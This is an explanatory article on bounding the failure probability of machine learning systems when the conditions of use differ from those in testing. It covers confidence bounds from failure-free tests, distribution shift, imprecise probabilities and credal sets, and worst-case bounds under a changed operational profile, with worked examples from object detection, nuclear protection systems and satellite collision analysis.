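# Interval bounds on the risk of machine learning systems when deployment differs from testing

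## Why does a good test result not settle how often a system fails in use?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument connects a claim, such as "this shutdown system fails at most once in a thousand calls", to evidence such as test records and analyses of the design. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for evidence and reasoning behind every safety claim. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites it as a good example. Test results are hard to connect to a claim about use because test conditions never match the conditions of use exactly, and with machine learning the difference can change the failure rate a great deal. An assessor can still state the risk as an interval between a lowest and a highest failure probability,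 with the gap between them reflecting what she does not know.

Many safety functions act only when needed. A reactor protection system monitors temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and shuts the reactor down when one of them leaves its safe range. Each incident that requires a shutdown is called a demand. For an automated vehicle, a demand may be a driving scenario or a whole trip, and for an image classifier it is one image. The probability of failure per demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from the conditions of use.

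Those last words carry much of the difficulty. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, divide demands into *m* kinds that never coincide. If kind *i* makes up a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the demands in use, and the system fails on a fraction *q<sub>i</sub>* of them, then

pfd = *p*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>m</sub>q<sub>m</sub>*.

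The list of shares *p<sub>i</sub>* is the operational profile, and the corresponding shares among the tests form the test profile. A pfd therefore depends on both the system and its use, so two users of one program can have different pfds if one more often enters inputs that trigger a fault. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that much testing deliberately favours hard cases, which helps find faults but is a poor guide to how often they cause failures in use. Removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes one every five years prevents 0.2.

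### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose that a tester does sample from the operational profile, and the system passes *N* independent tests without a failure. If the true pfd were *q*, the chance of passing one test would be 1 − *q*, and the chance of passing all of them (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>. A large *q* makes a clean record unlikely. The assessor picks a small probability of error α that she is willing to accept, and looks for the *q* at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

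(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup> = α.

Any pfd larger than *q* would produce a clean record even less often, so she rejects all larger values and claims, with confidence 1 − α, that the pfd is at most *q*. When *q* is small, it is approximately ln(1/α)/*N*.

The usual example comes from *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), in which surviving 4,602 demands without failure supports a pfd below 0.001 at 99% confidence. The formula above gives *N* = 4,602.9, which rounds up to 4,603. The two numbers correspond to two readings of "confidence". In the derivation above, the 99% describes the procedure: a system with a pfd above 0.001 would survive 4,603 demands in less than one in a hundred test campaigns. Bishop and colleagues instead mean that the pfd has a probability of 0.01 of exceeding 0.001, which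 requires a prior, a distribution for the pfd before any testing. With a uniform prior the exponent becomes *N* + 1, so 4,602 demands are enough.

Claiming a lower probability of failure on demand (pfd) requires proportionately more testing. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) list the number of failure-free demands needed. At 99% confidence, a pfd of 10<sup>−3</sup> requires about 4,600 and a pfd of 10<sup>−4</sup> about 46,000. At 95% confidence, they require about 3,000 and 30,000.

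The software-based primary protection system at the UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10<sup>−4</sup>. In the early 1990s, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the wider plant found that 10<sup>−3</sup> would be enough, partly because the simpler hardware backup could carry a stronger claim. Regulators accepted 10<sup>−3</sup> based on the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. The software went through 5,000 simulated demands only after licensing. By the formula, 5,000 passes give 99.3% confidence that the probability of failure is no worse than 10<sup>−3</sup>, but only 39% confidence that it is no worse than 10<sup>−4</sup>.

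IEC 61508, the international standard on functional safety, attaches five assumptions to this kind of result:

- the test data have the same distribution as the demands during operation;
- test runs are statistically independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure;
- an adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs;
- there are more than 100 test cases;
- no failure occurs in any of them.

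Bishop and Povyakalo find that four of these conditions can be met for a reactor protection system. The system resets after each shutdown, so runs start from the same state. The right answer is easy to check, since every simulated incident should end in a shutdown. The target probability of failure on demand already requires thousands of tests, and after a failure the developer corrects the software and restarts the count from zero. But the tester cannot ensure that the test data match operation, because the frequencies of rare incidents are uncertain and vary from one environment to another.

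Machine learning also makes it harder to ensure that test results are independent and that failures are detected. Neighbouring miles of driving share weather and traffic, and human labels contain mistakes. But the main problem is still whether test conditions match those in use, and the standard's requirement is strict. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in use must be identical to the earlier one, not just similar.

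### Four ways for use to differ from the test

An object detector for driving scenes makes the failures of that assumption concrete. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 annotated road images, and counted how many of the people in the validation images it found. Treat each person as a demand and each miss as a failure:

| Conditions | People | Missed | Share missed |
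|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 8,549 | 34.7% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 1,484 | 35.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 157 | 41.9% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 17 | 77.3% |

These rates show how much one component's failure rate can depend on conditions, and little of that variation is visible in the pooled figure. They are not failure rates for a whole vehicle, which sees the same person in many successive frames and may have other sensors.

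The overall miss rate can change in use because the mix of conditions changes, even if the detector performs the same in each condition. If a developer tests the detector with 98% of the people in clear daytime images and 2% in fog, the expected share of misses is 0.98 × 35.0% + 0.02 × 77.3%, or about 36%. If a town on a foggy coast then uses it with a split of 70 to 30, the share rises to about 48%. (The two mixes are invented; the miss rates are those in the table.) Statisticians call this change of mix covariate shift. It would be harmless if the detector failed equally often in all conditions, but training tends to improve accuracy on common cases by sacrificing accuracy on rare ones. The National Academies describe the same problem in medicine, where a hospital with many rural patients or military veterans adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital.

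In a **change of behaviour**, also known as conditional shift, the failure rate on the same kind of demand differs between test and use. For example, "rain, night" may mean a clean lens and bright street lamps in the test images but a smeared lens and an unlit road in service, so the miss rate differs under the same label. Simulators can have this problem even when a tester reproduces the mix of scenarios perfectly, because the failure rate in each scenario can still be wrong. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). Part of the gap may be due to chance, and more runs would shrink that part. The rest is the simulator's bias, which remains until the simulator is improved.

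Whether a difference between testing and use counts as a change of mix or a change of behaviour depends on how finely the assessor divides the demands. If she treats "smeared lens" as a separate kind of demand, what would have been a change of behaviour becomes a change of mix. That helps only if she thought of smeared lenses in advance and has tests for them.

Some kinds of demand that occur in use may never be tested. The validation images include only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Without that image, the test record would contain no evidence about such trucks. In the formula, an untested kind contributes a factor of (1 − *q<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>0</sup> = 1 to the probability of a clean record whatever its failure rate, so a clean record is possible even if the system fails on that kind every time. If untested kinds make up 0.2% of the demands in use, the true pfd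 could be 0.002 even for a system that is perfect on everything else, which would make the claim of 0.001 false.

Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a conventional program that stops performing its critical function when a combination of inputs, unknown to the customer, switches it into maintenance mode. The operating history contains no such input because nobody thought it relevant. On open roads, an assessor cannot list every such gap. The National Academies expect new kinds of objects and vehicles to appear even within the domain engineers designed the system for. They want a novelty detector to catch these, but estimates of the detector's error rate rely on the assumption that the novelties in the test set resemble future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

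If the developer retrains the detector on thousands of foggy images, the table above describes a detector that is no longer in use. Such retraining is normal for systems in open environments, where the National Academies want developers to collect data on each novelty and retrain. But retraining a system to handle an untested kind of demand weakens the evidence from tests on all the other kinds. The nuclear industry starts the count again after a change, but under that rule a frequently updated vehicle would never have enough evidence. Old results are surely worth something after a small update, and Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a useful approximation in practice. How much the old results are worth is debatable, and the formula has no term for it.

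### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

A confidence interval expresses only part of the uncertainty about how often a system will fail in use. Bishop and colleagues separate aleatory uncertainty, which lies in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which lies in our beliefs about it. If a fixed conventional program fails on an input in a given state, it will fail every time it receives that input in that state. The aleatory uncertainty is therefore about which inputs arrive, and the probability of failure on demand (pfd) measures it. We are also uncertain about the value of the pfd and about whether the tests resemble operation. Both of these uncertainties are epistemic, but running more of the same tests reduces only the first.

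The detector missed 8,549 of 24,650 people, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 34.1% to 35.3% for its miss rate, if the cases are independent. The foggy town's rate of 48% is far outside that interval. The fog miss rate behind this figure is based on only 22 people, 17 of whom were missed, but even if it were 55%, roughly the bottom of its 95% interval, the town's rate would still be 41%. The detector's narrow interval is correct for images with the same mix and the same miss rates as the validation set.

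The general point takes one line of algebra. Write *p̂<sub>i</sub>* and *q̂<sub>i</sub>* for the shares and the true failure rates under test conditions. As the number of tests grows, the observed failure rate settles on Σ *p̂<sub>i</sub>q̂<sub>i</sub>*, and the interval closes around that value. The pfd in use is Σ *p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>*, and the difference is

Σ *p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>* − Σ *p̂<sub>i</sub>q̂<sub>i</sub>* = Σ (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *p̂<sub>i</sub>*) *q̂<sub>i</sub>* + Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* (*q<sub>i</sub>* − *q̂<sub>i</sub>*).

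The sum with *p<sub>i</sub>* − *p̂<sub>i</sub>* is the effect of a new mix, and the sum with *q<sub>i</sub>* − *q̂<sub>i</sub>* is the effect of changed behaviour, whether the surroundings or a system update caused it. An untested kind has *p̂<sub>i</sub>* = 0 and a *q̂<sub>i</sub>* that no test has measured. The right-hand side does not include the number of tests, so running more tests on the wrong profile makes a wrong result look more convincing by narrowing the interval around it.

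Zhao makes the same point about current AI systems: more observations reduce sampling uncertainty but don't correct an unrepresentative profile. The National Academies go further and conclude that today's machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, in part because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. They propose redesigning the components to be accurate across the whole operating domain. If that succeeded, the mix would matter much less, but someone would still have to demonstrate the accuracy in every part of the domain, including the foggy part with 22 people in it.

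Bishop and colleagues say that an assessor's doubt about the assumptions should lower her confidence in the claim, but concede that the size of the reduction is hard to quantify and likely to rest on expert judgement. In the foggy town, she can be somewhat more precise. If she trusts the miss rates in the table and knows only that fog accounts for between 2% and 30% of the demands, she can calculate the result for every profile in that range (such a set of distributions is called a credal set) and report that the detector misses between 36% and 48% of people.

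## What does an interval of probabilities say that one number does not?

The assessor's range of 36% to 48% for the foggy town comes from a credal set, which contains every distribution that her knowledge does not rule out. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability it has under any of these distributions, and its upper probability is the largest. If a miss has an upper probability of 48%, a detection has a lower probability of 52%, because detections are least likely under the distribution where misses are most likely.

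One number cannot show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. Someone who must name a single probability of heads would probably say 0.5 for both. If she can use a set of probabilities, called a credal set, she can say 0.5 for the fair coin and 0 to 1 for the other.

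The interval's meaning depends on whether a correct probability exists. The robust reading is that one does, but the assessor doesn't know which distribution in the set is the true one. For example, a definite share of the town's traffic occurs in fog, and a year of weather records would narrow the range. The bound holds as long as the set contains the true distribution.

Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* shaped the field, interprets the interval in terms of bets, without assuming a true probability. For a ticket that pays £1 if the system fails on the next demand, the lower probability is the highest price at which the assessor would buy, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell. At prices in between, she declines to trade. An assessor with a single probability has no such gap, because at every price she should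 be willing to do at least one of the two. Walley's reading suits questions with no frequency to measure, such as whether a design review overlooked a fault, but the robust reading is more natural for operational profiles.

### Learning from a test record

Suppose first that the assessor has a single prior for the pfd, from the family of Beta distributions. She chooses its mean *t*, the failure probability she expects before testing, and its strength *s*, the number of tests that this expectation is worth. After *k* failures in *n* tests, her probability that the next demand fails is

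(*k* + *st*) / (*n* + *s*),

as if she had already seen *s* tests with *st* failures among them. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (the Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to more than two outcomes) fixes *s* and lets *t* take every value between 0 and 1. Before any tests, the probability of failure can be anything from 0 to 1. Afterwards it lies between

*k* / (*n* + *s*) and (*k* + *s*) / (*n* + *s*).

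With no failures in 1,000 tests and *s* = 2, the interval runs from 0 to 2/1,002, or about 0.002.

This bounds the chance that the next demand fails, averaged over what the assessor still doesn't know about the pfd. The pfd itself could be higher. Under the most pessimistic priors in the set, it has about a 40% chance of exceeding 0.002. Confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001 ranges from 26% to 100% across the set, and is 63% under the uniform prior (*t* = 1/2).

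The strength *s* controls how fast the interval narrows. The interval's width is *s*/(*n* + *s*), so it falls from 1 before testing to one half after *s* tests. After many tests with no failures, the upper value is roughly *s*/*n*, so doubling *s* raises it as much as discarding half the tests would. Walley suggested a value of *s* between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), but the assessor cannot tell from the test results which value is right.

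Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, found *s* = 2 too small for modelling how often redundant components fail together. In their example, a system of four components had 36 failure events, 35 in which one component failed and one in which two failed. The analyst had expected three components to fail in at most 1.5% of events. With *s* = 2, the 36 events lower that upper value to below 0.1%, which is a strong conclusion to draw from so few events. Letting *s* range from 1 to 10 lowers it only to 0.33%. To choose the top of the range, they would ask the analyst how many single-component failures she would have to see before halving her upper probability of a multiple failure.

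Their complaint applies to an analyst who starts with narrow bounds. If she had started from ignorance, with *t* anywhere between 0 and 1, *s* = 2 would have given an upper value of 2/38, or about 0.053.

The imprecise Dirichlet model treats the next demand as one more draw from the test conditions, so it does not account for a mismatch between testing and use. But an assessor can apply it to the operational profile. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) divides driving conditions into 32 combinations of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. It combines the count for each with a prior whose strength ranges from 5 to 20, so the estimated profile is a credal set.

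### When the data contradict the prior

Suppose an engineer who worked on an earlier detector expects the new one to miss 30% to 40% of people in fog, and gives that expectation the weight of 20 observations. The new detector then misses 17 of the 22 people in the test images, or 77%. With *s* fixed at 20, the updated interval is 55% to 60%. If the detector had missed 8 of the 22, much as the engineer expected, the interval would have been 33% to 38%. Both intervals are 4.8 percentage points wide. But the engineer should be less sure of the miss rate after 17 misses than after 8, because either her experience with the earlier detector doesn't apply to the new one or the 22 people were unusually hard to detect.

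Fixing *s* causes the problem, because the width then depends only on the number of tests. A single prior does no better: it averages the conflict away and leaves "a false sense of certainty", in the words of *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016). Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin showed in 2009 that the interval responds to conflict if the strength varies as well as the mean. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, give the width. If the prior mean ranges from *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>2</sub> and the strength from *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>2</sub>, it is

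*s*<sub>2</sub>(*t*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>) / (*s*<sub>2</sub> + *n*) + *d* · *n*(*s*<sub>2</sub> − *s*<sub>1</sub>) / [(*s*<sub>1</sub> + *n*)(*s*<sub>2</sub> + *n*)],

where *d* is the distance from the observed failure rate to the nearest prior mean in the range. If the observed rate falls inside the range, *d* is zero and the extra term vanishes.

When the engineer lets the strength range from 5 to 20, the interval for 8 misses is still 33% to 38%, but the interval for 17 misses widens to 55% to 70%. Even so, it excludes the observed rate of 77%, because every prior in the set pulls the estimate towards 40%. The extra width is best treated as a reason to check whether the prior or the sample is at fault.

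### Weight on "don't know"

Dempster-Shafer theory derives its intervals from weights on sets of possibilities. Suppose a roadside sensor in the foggy town logs the weather for 100 trips. It records clear weather on 60 trips and fog on 10. On 20 trips it detects moisture but can't distinguish rain from fog, and on the other 10 it records nothing. A mass function assigns each group's share of the trips to the set of conditions that its log entries allow: 0.6 to "clear", 0.1 to "fog", 0.2 to "rain or fog", and 0.1 to "clear, rain or fog", which means the weather is unknown.

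The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with it. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) describes belief as the positive support for a claim and plausibility as the lack of evidence against it.

| Weather on a trip | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
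| Clear | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Rain | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fog | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Rain or fog | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Every belief function corresponds to a credal set, which consists of all the probability distributions obtained by dividing each ambiguous weight among the conditions it allows, in any proportions. The probability of fog ranges from 0.1, if fog receives none of the ambiguous weight, to 0.4, if it receives all of it. The credal set's lower and upper probabilities are the beliefs and plausibilities in the table.

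Credal sets can express some partial knowledge that belief functions cannot. Suppose the assessor knows only that none of the three kinds of weather accounts for more than half of the trips. Each kind then has a lower probability of 0, so a mass function would have to give each single kind a mass of 0. Each pair of kinds has a lower probability of 0.5, because the third kind accounts for at most half of the trips, so each of the three pairs would need a mass of 0.5. These masses add up to 1.5, but masses must sum to 1.

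The two theories also have different rules for updating on new information. Suppose the assessor learns that it was not raining on a particular trip. With a credal set, she updates every distribution by Bayes' rule and takes the lowest and highest probabilities of fog. If the 20 damp trips were all rainy and the 10 unrecorded ones clear, then 10 of the 80 trips without rain were foggy, or 12.5%. If all 30 of these trips were foggy, the share is 40%. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine evidence in Dempster-Shafer theory, instead removes rain from each set and keeps the set's weight. The 0.2 on "rain or fog" therefore goes entirely to "fog", and the interval becomes 30% to 40%. For counts of trips, 12.5% to 40% is right, since the damp trips may all have been rainy. Dempster's rule makes more sense when the weights describe how far to trust a source.

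### The case against a single number

Troffaes and colleagues show how much the choice of prior can change a conclusion. Given the same 36 failure events, a prior built around the analyst's expectations puts the probability that the next event will involve three components at 0.003, while a uniform prior puts it at 0.025. Neither prior is absurd, and an assessor who reports only one of these numbers hides an eightfold difference.

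Bayesians answer that a single distribution already shows how much evidence supports it, because probabilities based on more evidence change less when new evidence arrives. Seeing one head hardly changes the probability of heads for a coin already tossed a hundred times, but changes it a lot for a coin nobody has tossed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this captures the difference in evidence, but notes that it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the well-tested coin, since both bets have the same expected value.

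Balch and colleagues argue that a single distribution can also mislead systematically. Satellite operators estimate from tracking data how closely two objects will pass, and compute a collision probability from the estimate and its error. Let *R* be the combined radius of the two objects and *S* the standard deviation of the estimated miss distance in each direction. The computed probability is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit, and with normally distributed errors it is then

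1 − exp(−*R*² / 2*S*²).

If *S* is ten times *R*, this comes to 0.5%. The operator will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss each other, even if they are about to collide. Worse tracking lowers the computed risk further, because it spreads the distribution over a larger area and leaves less of it in the small region where the objects touch.

A low alarm threshold only partly helps. A NASA group treats any encounter with a computed probability above 4.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions when *S* is ten times *R*, 65% when it is twenty times *R*, and none when it is above about 34 times *R*. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, the error would have to be below about 170 metres for the threshold to catch any head-on collisions, and errors of hundreds of metres are common.

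Their false confidence theorem generalises the example. The theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability density of bounded height for an unknown quantity, as most Bayesian analyses do. For any true value, and any α and *p* between 0 and 1, some false claim about the quantity has a chance of at least *p*, over the possible data, of receiving a probability of at least 1 − α. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the density can put hardly any probability inside it. The claim that the quantity lies outside this region is false, but it receives nearly all the probability.

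This matters only if someone cares about such a small region, which Balch and colleagues say analysts must check case by case. A satellite operator does care, because a collision occupies a tiny part of the space of possible passes. The claim "the pfd is at most 0.001" seems less vulnerable to this problem, because the region where it is false, from 0.001 to 1, is large. With a uniform prior, 99% confidence in the claim requires passing 4,602 tests, and a system that violates the claim has at most about a 1% chance of passing them all.

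Balch and colleagues would allow only methods that have at most an α chance of assigning a belief of 1 − α or more to a false claim. Some non-additive belief functions also fail this test, so using an interval does not guarantee passing it. Ordinary confidence regions pass if the analyst assigns a belief of 1 − α to claims that hold throughout the region and no belief to any others. If the region for a poorly tracked pair of satellites includes both hits and misses, "collision" and "no collision" each have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. An operator who draws a 99.9% region around each satellite and manoeuvres whenever the regions overlap keeps the collision rate below about 0.23%. Under this rule, poor tracking leads to more alarms, which better data can clear.

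A Bayesian can object that the theorem assumes a fixed truth, such as two satellites on a collision course, whereas a satellite operator deals with thousands of encounters, nearly all of them misses. If the operator's prior matches how often each kind of encounter occurs, about 0.5% of the encounters given a collision probability of 0.5% will end in a collision, so that probability is correct. But the assessor of a new machine learning system rarely has a population of comparable systems from which to take such a prior.

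She can still choose a prior carefully and check how the answer changes under others, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. For the 1,000 clean tests, her confidence would be 63% under the uniform prior but as low as 26% under other priors in the imprecise Dirichlet set. Someone who uses a credal set on the robust reading would do the same calculation, and they would differ only on whether to report 63% with a caveat or 26% to 100%. The interval is better when other people will put the result into a larger calculation, where a caveat is easily lost. Trying a few alternative priors can also miss the worst one. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by finding the worst answer over all priors that satisfy a few stated constraints.

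### Ignorance that never learns

A credal set can be so wide that passing more tests never narrows its interval. Suppose that the pfd is either 0 or 0.01 and the system passes 1,000 tests. Someone who initially gave the two values equal chances now gives 0.01 a probability of about 0.004%, while someone who was initially 99.999% sure that the pfd was 0.01 still gives it 81%. However many tests the system passes, a prior probability close enough to 1 keeps the probability of 0.01 high, so a credal set that includes every prior probability between 0 and 1 still yields an interval from 0 to 1.

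Walley accepted this. He had proved that, under two natural principles of ignorance, only the interval from 0 to 1 represents a complete lack of knowledge, as *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) recounts. He considered that state trivial and did not think it should be expected to be useful in practice, but priors close to it can still learn. Before any tests, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives the interval from 0 to 1 for the next demand, yet it can learn because it fixes *s*, which rules out the priors that data would change least. If *s* could be any size, the upper value (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*) could come arbitrarily close to 1 after any number of tests.

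Even this no longer holds if the check for failures is unreliable. Priors with *t* close to 1 put almost all their weight on systems that fail nearly every time. If the check is perfect, a single pass proves that the system does not always fail. But if the check sometimes records a failure as a pass, however rarely, a system that always fails still has a small chance of a clean record. Priors with *t* close enough to 1 then outweigh the evidence of a clean record, and the upper probability stays at 1. Human labels contain mistakes, so an assessor of a machine learning system would have to state an upper limit for *t* to exclude such priors.

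### Intervals that widen

New information can also make an interval wider, an effect called dilation. Suppose a long record shows that a vehicle fails on exactly 1% of trips. Half the trips are on motorways and half on city streets, but nobody noted where the failures happened. The next trip has a failure probability of 1%. If the assessor then learns that it will be on a motorway, the probability could be anything from 0, if all the failures were in the city, to 2%, if none were. The interval is also 0 to 2% if the assessor learns that the trip will be in the city.

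The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a sign that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. He asks why the assessor does not already hold the wide interval if she will end up with it whatever she learns. The intervals for motorways and city streets have the same bounds, but a high failure rate on one means a low rate on the other. Any distribution that gives motorways a 2% failure rate gives city streets a rate of zero, and the average is 1% under every distribution. That average is correct for a trip drawn at random, but it does not describe motorways alone.

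Dilation still causes a problem for decisions. In standard Bayesian theory, free information never makes a decision worse on average. But an assessor who requires the upper probability to be at most 1.5% will approve the next trip if she doesn't ask about the road, and refuse it if she does, whatever the answer. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines whether a different update rule, or a ban on credal sets that dilate, would avoid this. An assessor can at least say which demands a bound applies to, so that nobody uses an average over all roads as a bound for one of them.

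### Choosing with an interval

When the intervals for two options overlap, one option may be better under some distributions in the credal set and worse under others. Critics object that this can leave decision-makers unable to choose. Defenders reply that the evidence is sometimes insufficient to rank the options, and that an honest report should make this clear. Even then, a safety authority must either approve the system or refuse it.

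The worst-case decision rule rates each option by its lowest expected value under any distribution in the credal set, and picks the option with the highest rating. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example illustrates this rule. The urn holds 90 marbles; 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions.

| The bet wins if the marble is | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
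| Blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rule ranks red above blue, but "blue or yellow" above "red or yellow". Many people in experiments choose the same way, although no single probability distribution can justify both choices. Choosing red over blue implies that red is more likely than blue, while choosing "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow" implies the opposite.

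Someone who applies the worst-case rule to each choice in a sequence can miss a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet has a worst case of −10, so someone who judges them separately refuses both, although accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga concluded that rational people need precise probabilities, but later acknowledged that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets. Someone who applies the worst-case rule to whole plans instead of single bets also accepts both. In a safety case, this is a reason to judge a programme of tests, restrictions and releases as a whole.

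The rule also depends only on the worst case. It would replace the foggy town's detector, which misses between 36% and 48% of people, with a rival known to miss exactly 47%, though the first detector is better under nearly every mix of weather in the range. That gives up a lot to lower the worst-case miss rate by one percentage point, but an authority that has promised the public a limit may think it worthwhile.

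The choice of rule can decide whether the system with 1,000 clean tests is approved. Suppose the authority requires a probability of at most 0.001 that the system fails on the next demand. The uniform prior gives 1/1,002, which is just low enough. The worst case in the imprecise Dirichlet set is 2/1,002, so under that rule the authority would refuse approval until the system had passed 1,998 tests without a failure.

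## How does the risk bound change when the mix of conditions changes?

The decision about the 1,000 clean tests assumed that the next demand would come from the same conditions as the tests. An assessor can drop that assumption if she can sort demands into classes, knows how many tests each class received, and expects the system's probability of failure on each class to be the same in use as in testing. She can then use the old test record to compute a bound for any new mix of these classes.

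### One budget for all the classes

Suppose the system has passed *n<sub>i</sub>* tests in each of *m* classes, *N* in total, without a failure. As before, its pfd is the sum of the class failure rates *q<sub>i</sub>*, weighted by their shares *p<sub>i</sub>* of the demands in use. Bishop and Povyakalo begin with the chance of a clean record, which for given failure rates is

(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*n*<sub>1</sub></sup> × (1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*n*<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × (1 − *q<sub>m</sub>*)<sup>*n<sub>m</sub>*</sup>.

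The assessor keeps every combination of failure rates for which this chance is at least α, and rejects the rest. As with a single failure rate, she rejects the true combination in fewer than α of all test campaigns. Her bound is the largest pfd that any remaining combination produces. The shares *p<sub>i</sub>* do not affect which combinations remain, so she can compute bounds for any number of mixes without lowering the confidence level.

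Finding the exact maximum takes a numerical search, but a small concession gives a formula. Since 1 − *q* is never larger than e<sup>−*q*</sup>, putting e<sup>−*q*</sup> in its place keeps a few extra combinations and can only raise the bound. After taking logarithms, the condition for keeping a combination becomes

*n*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n<sub>m</sub>q<sub>m</sub>* ≤ ln(1/α).

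The right-hand side is a fixed total shared among the classes, about 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Raising the failure rate of class *i* by a small amount uses *n<sub>i</sub>* times that amount of the total and adds *p<sub>i</sub>* times that amount to the pfd. Each unit of the total used on class *i* therefore adds *p<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>* to the pfd, and the worst case uses all of it on the class where this ratio is largest.

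Bishop and Povyakalo picture the classes as bins. The bin for class *i* holds at most *p<sub>i</sub>*, because a failure rate cannot exceed 1, and once the worst bin is full the remaining budget goes into the next worst. The first bin never overflows if its class has had at least ln(1/α) tests, which means three at 95% confidence and five at 99%. The bound is then

pfd ≤ max(*p<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>*) · ln(1/α).

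When the test profile matches the operational profile, every ratio equals 1/*N* and the formula reduces to the usual ln(1/α)/*N*. When the profiles differ, write *p̂<sub>i</sub>* = *n<sub>i</sub>*/*N* for the share of tests in class *i*, and let *k* be the class whose share has grown by the largest factor. The largest ratio is then *p<sub>k</sub>*/(*N p̂<sub>k</sub>*), so the bound is *S* times the usual one, where

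*S* = *p<sub>k</sub>*/*p̂<sub>k</sub>*.

*N*/*S* tests with the new mix would give the same bound. Bishop and Povyakalo call these the relevant tests. *N*/*S* is also the size of the largest set with the new mix that the assessor could draw from the old record, using every test in class *k* and only some of those in the other classes.

### Six tests out of three thousand

Their example has 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes. With a matching profile, the 95% bound is just under 0.001. Suppose that class 3, the rarest, then gains 0.1 in frequency at the expense of class 5:

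| Class | Tests | Share of tests | New share in use | Relevant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 23.5 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 58.8 |

The scale factor is 0.102/0.002 = 51, so the bound rises to 0.0509 and only about 59 of the 3,000 tests remain relevant. The exact search gives a bound of 0.0401. The formula gives a higher bound because its approximation is poor for a class with six tests. It allows class 3 a failure rate of 50%, while the exact condition allows 39%. Both bounds depend entirely on the six tests in class 3, so doubling the number of tests in every other class would not change them.

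Running extra tests, which Bishop and Povyakalo call padding, prevents most of this. If a class might gain up to 0.1, the tester adds 0.1 × 3,000 = 300 tests to it. Class 3 then has 306 tests, and its ratio of share to tests after the gain is 0.102/306, or 1/3,000 again. But if only class 3 is padded and any class might gain 0.1, the worst case is class 1, which could reach a share of 0.178 with only 234 tests, and the bound is about 0.0023. (Their table has 0.0022, but the formula and the factor of 2.3 in their text both give 0.0023.) With 300 extra tests in every class, 4,500 tests in total, the original bound of 0.001 holds for every mix in which no class gains more than 0.1.

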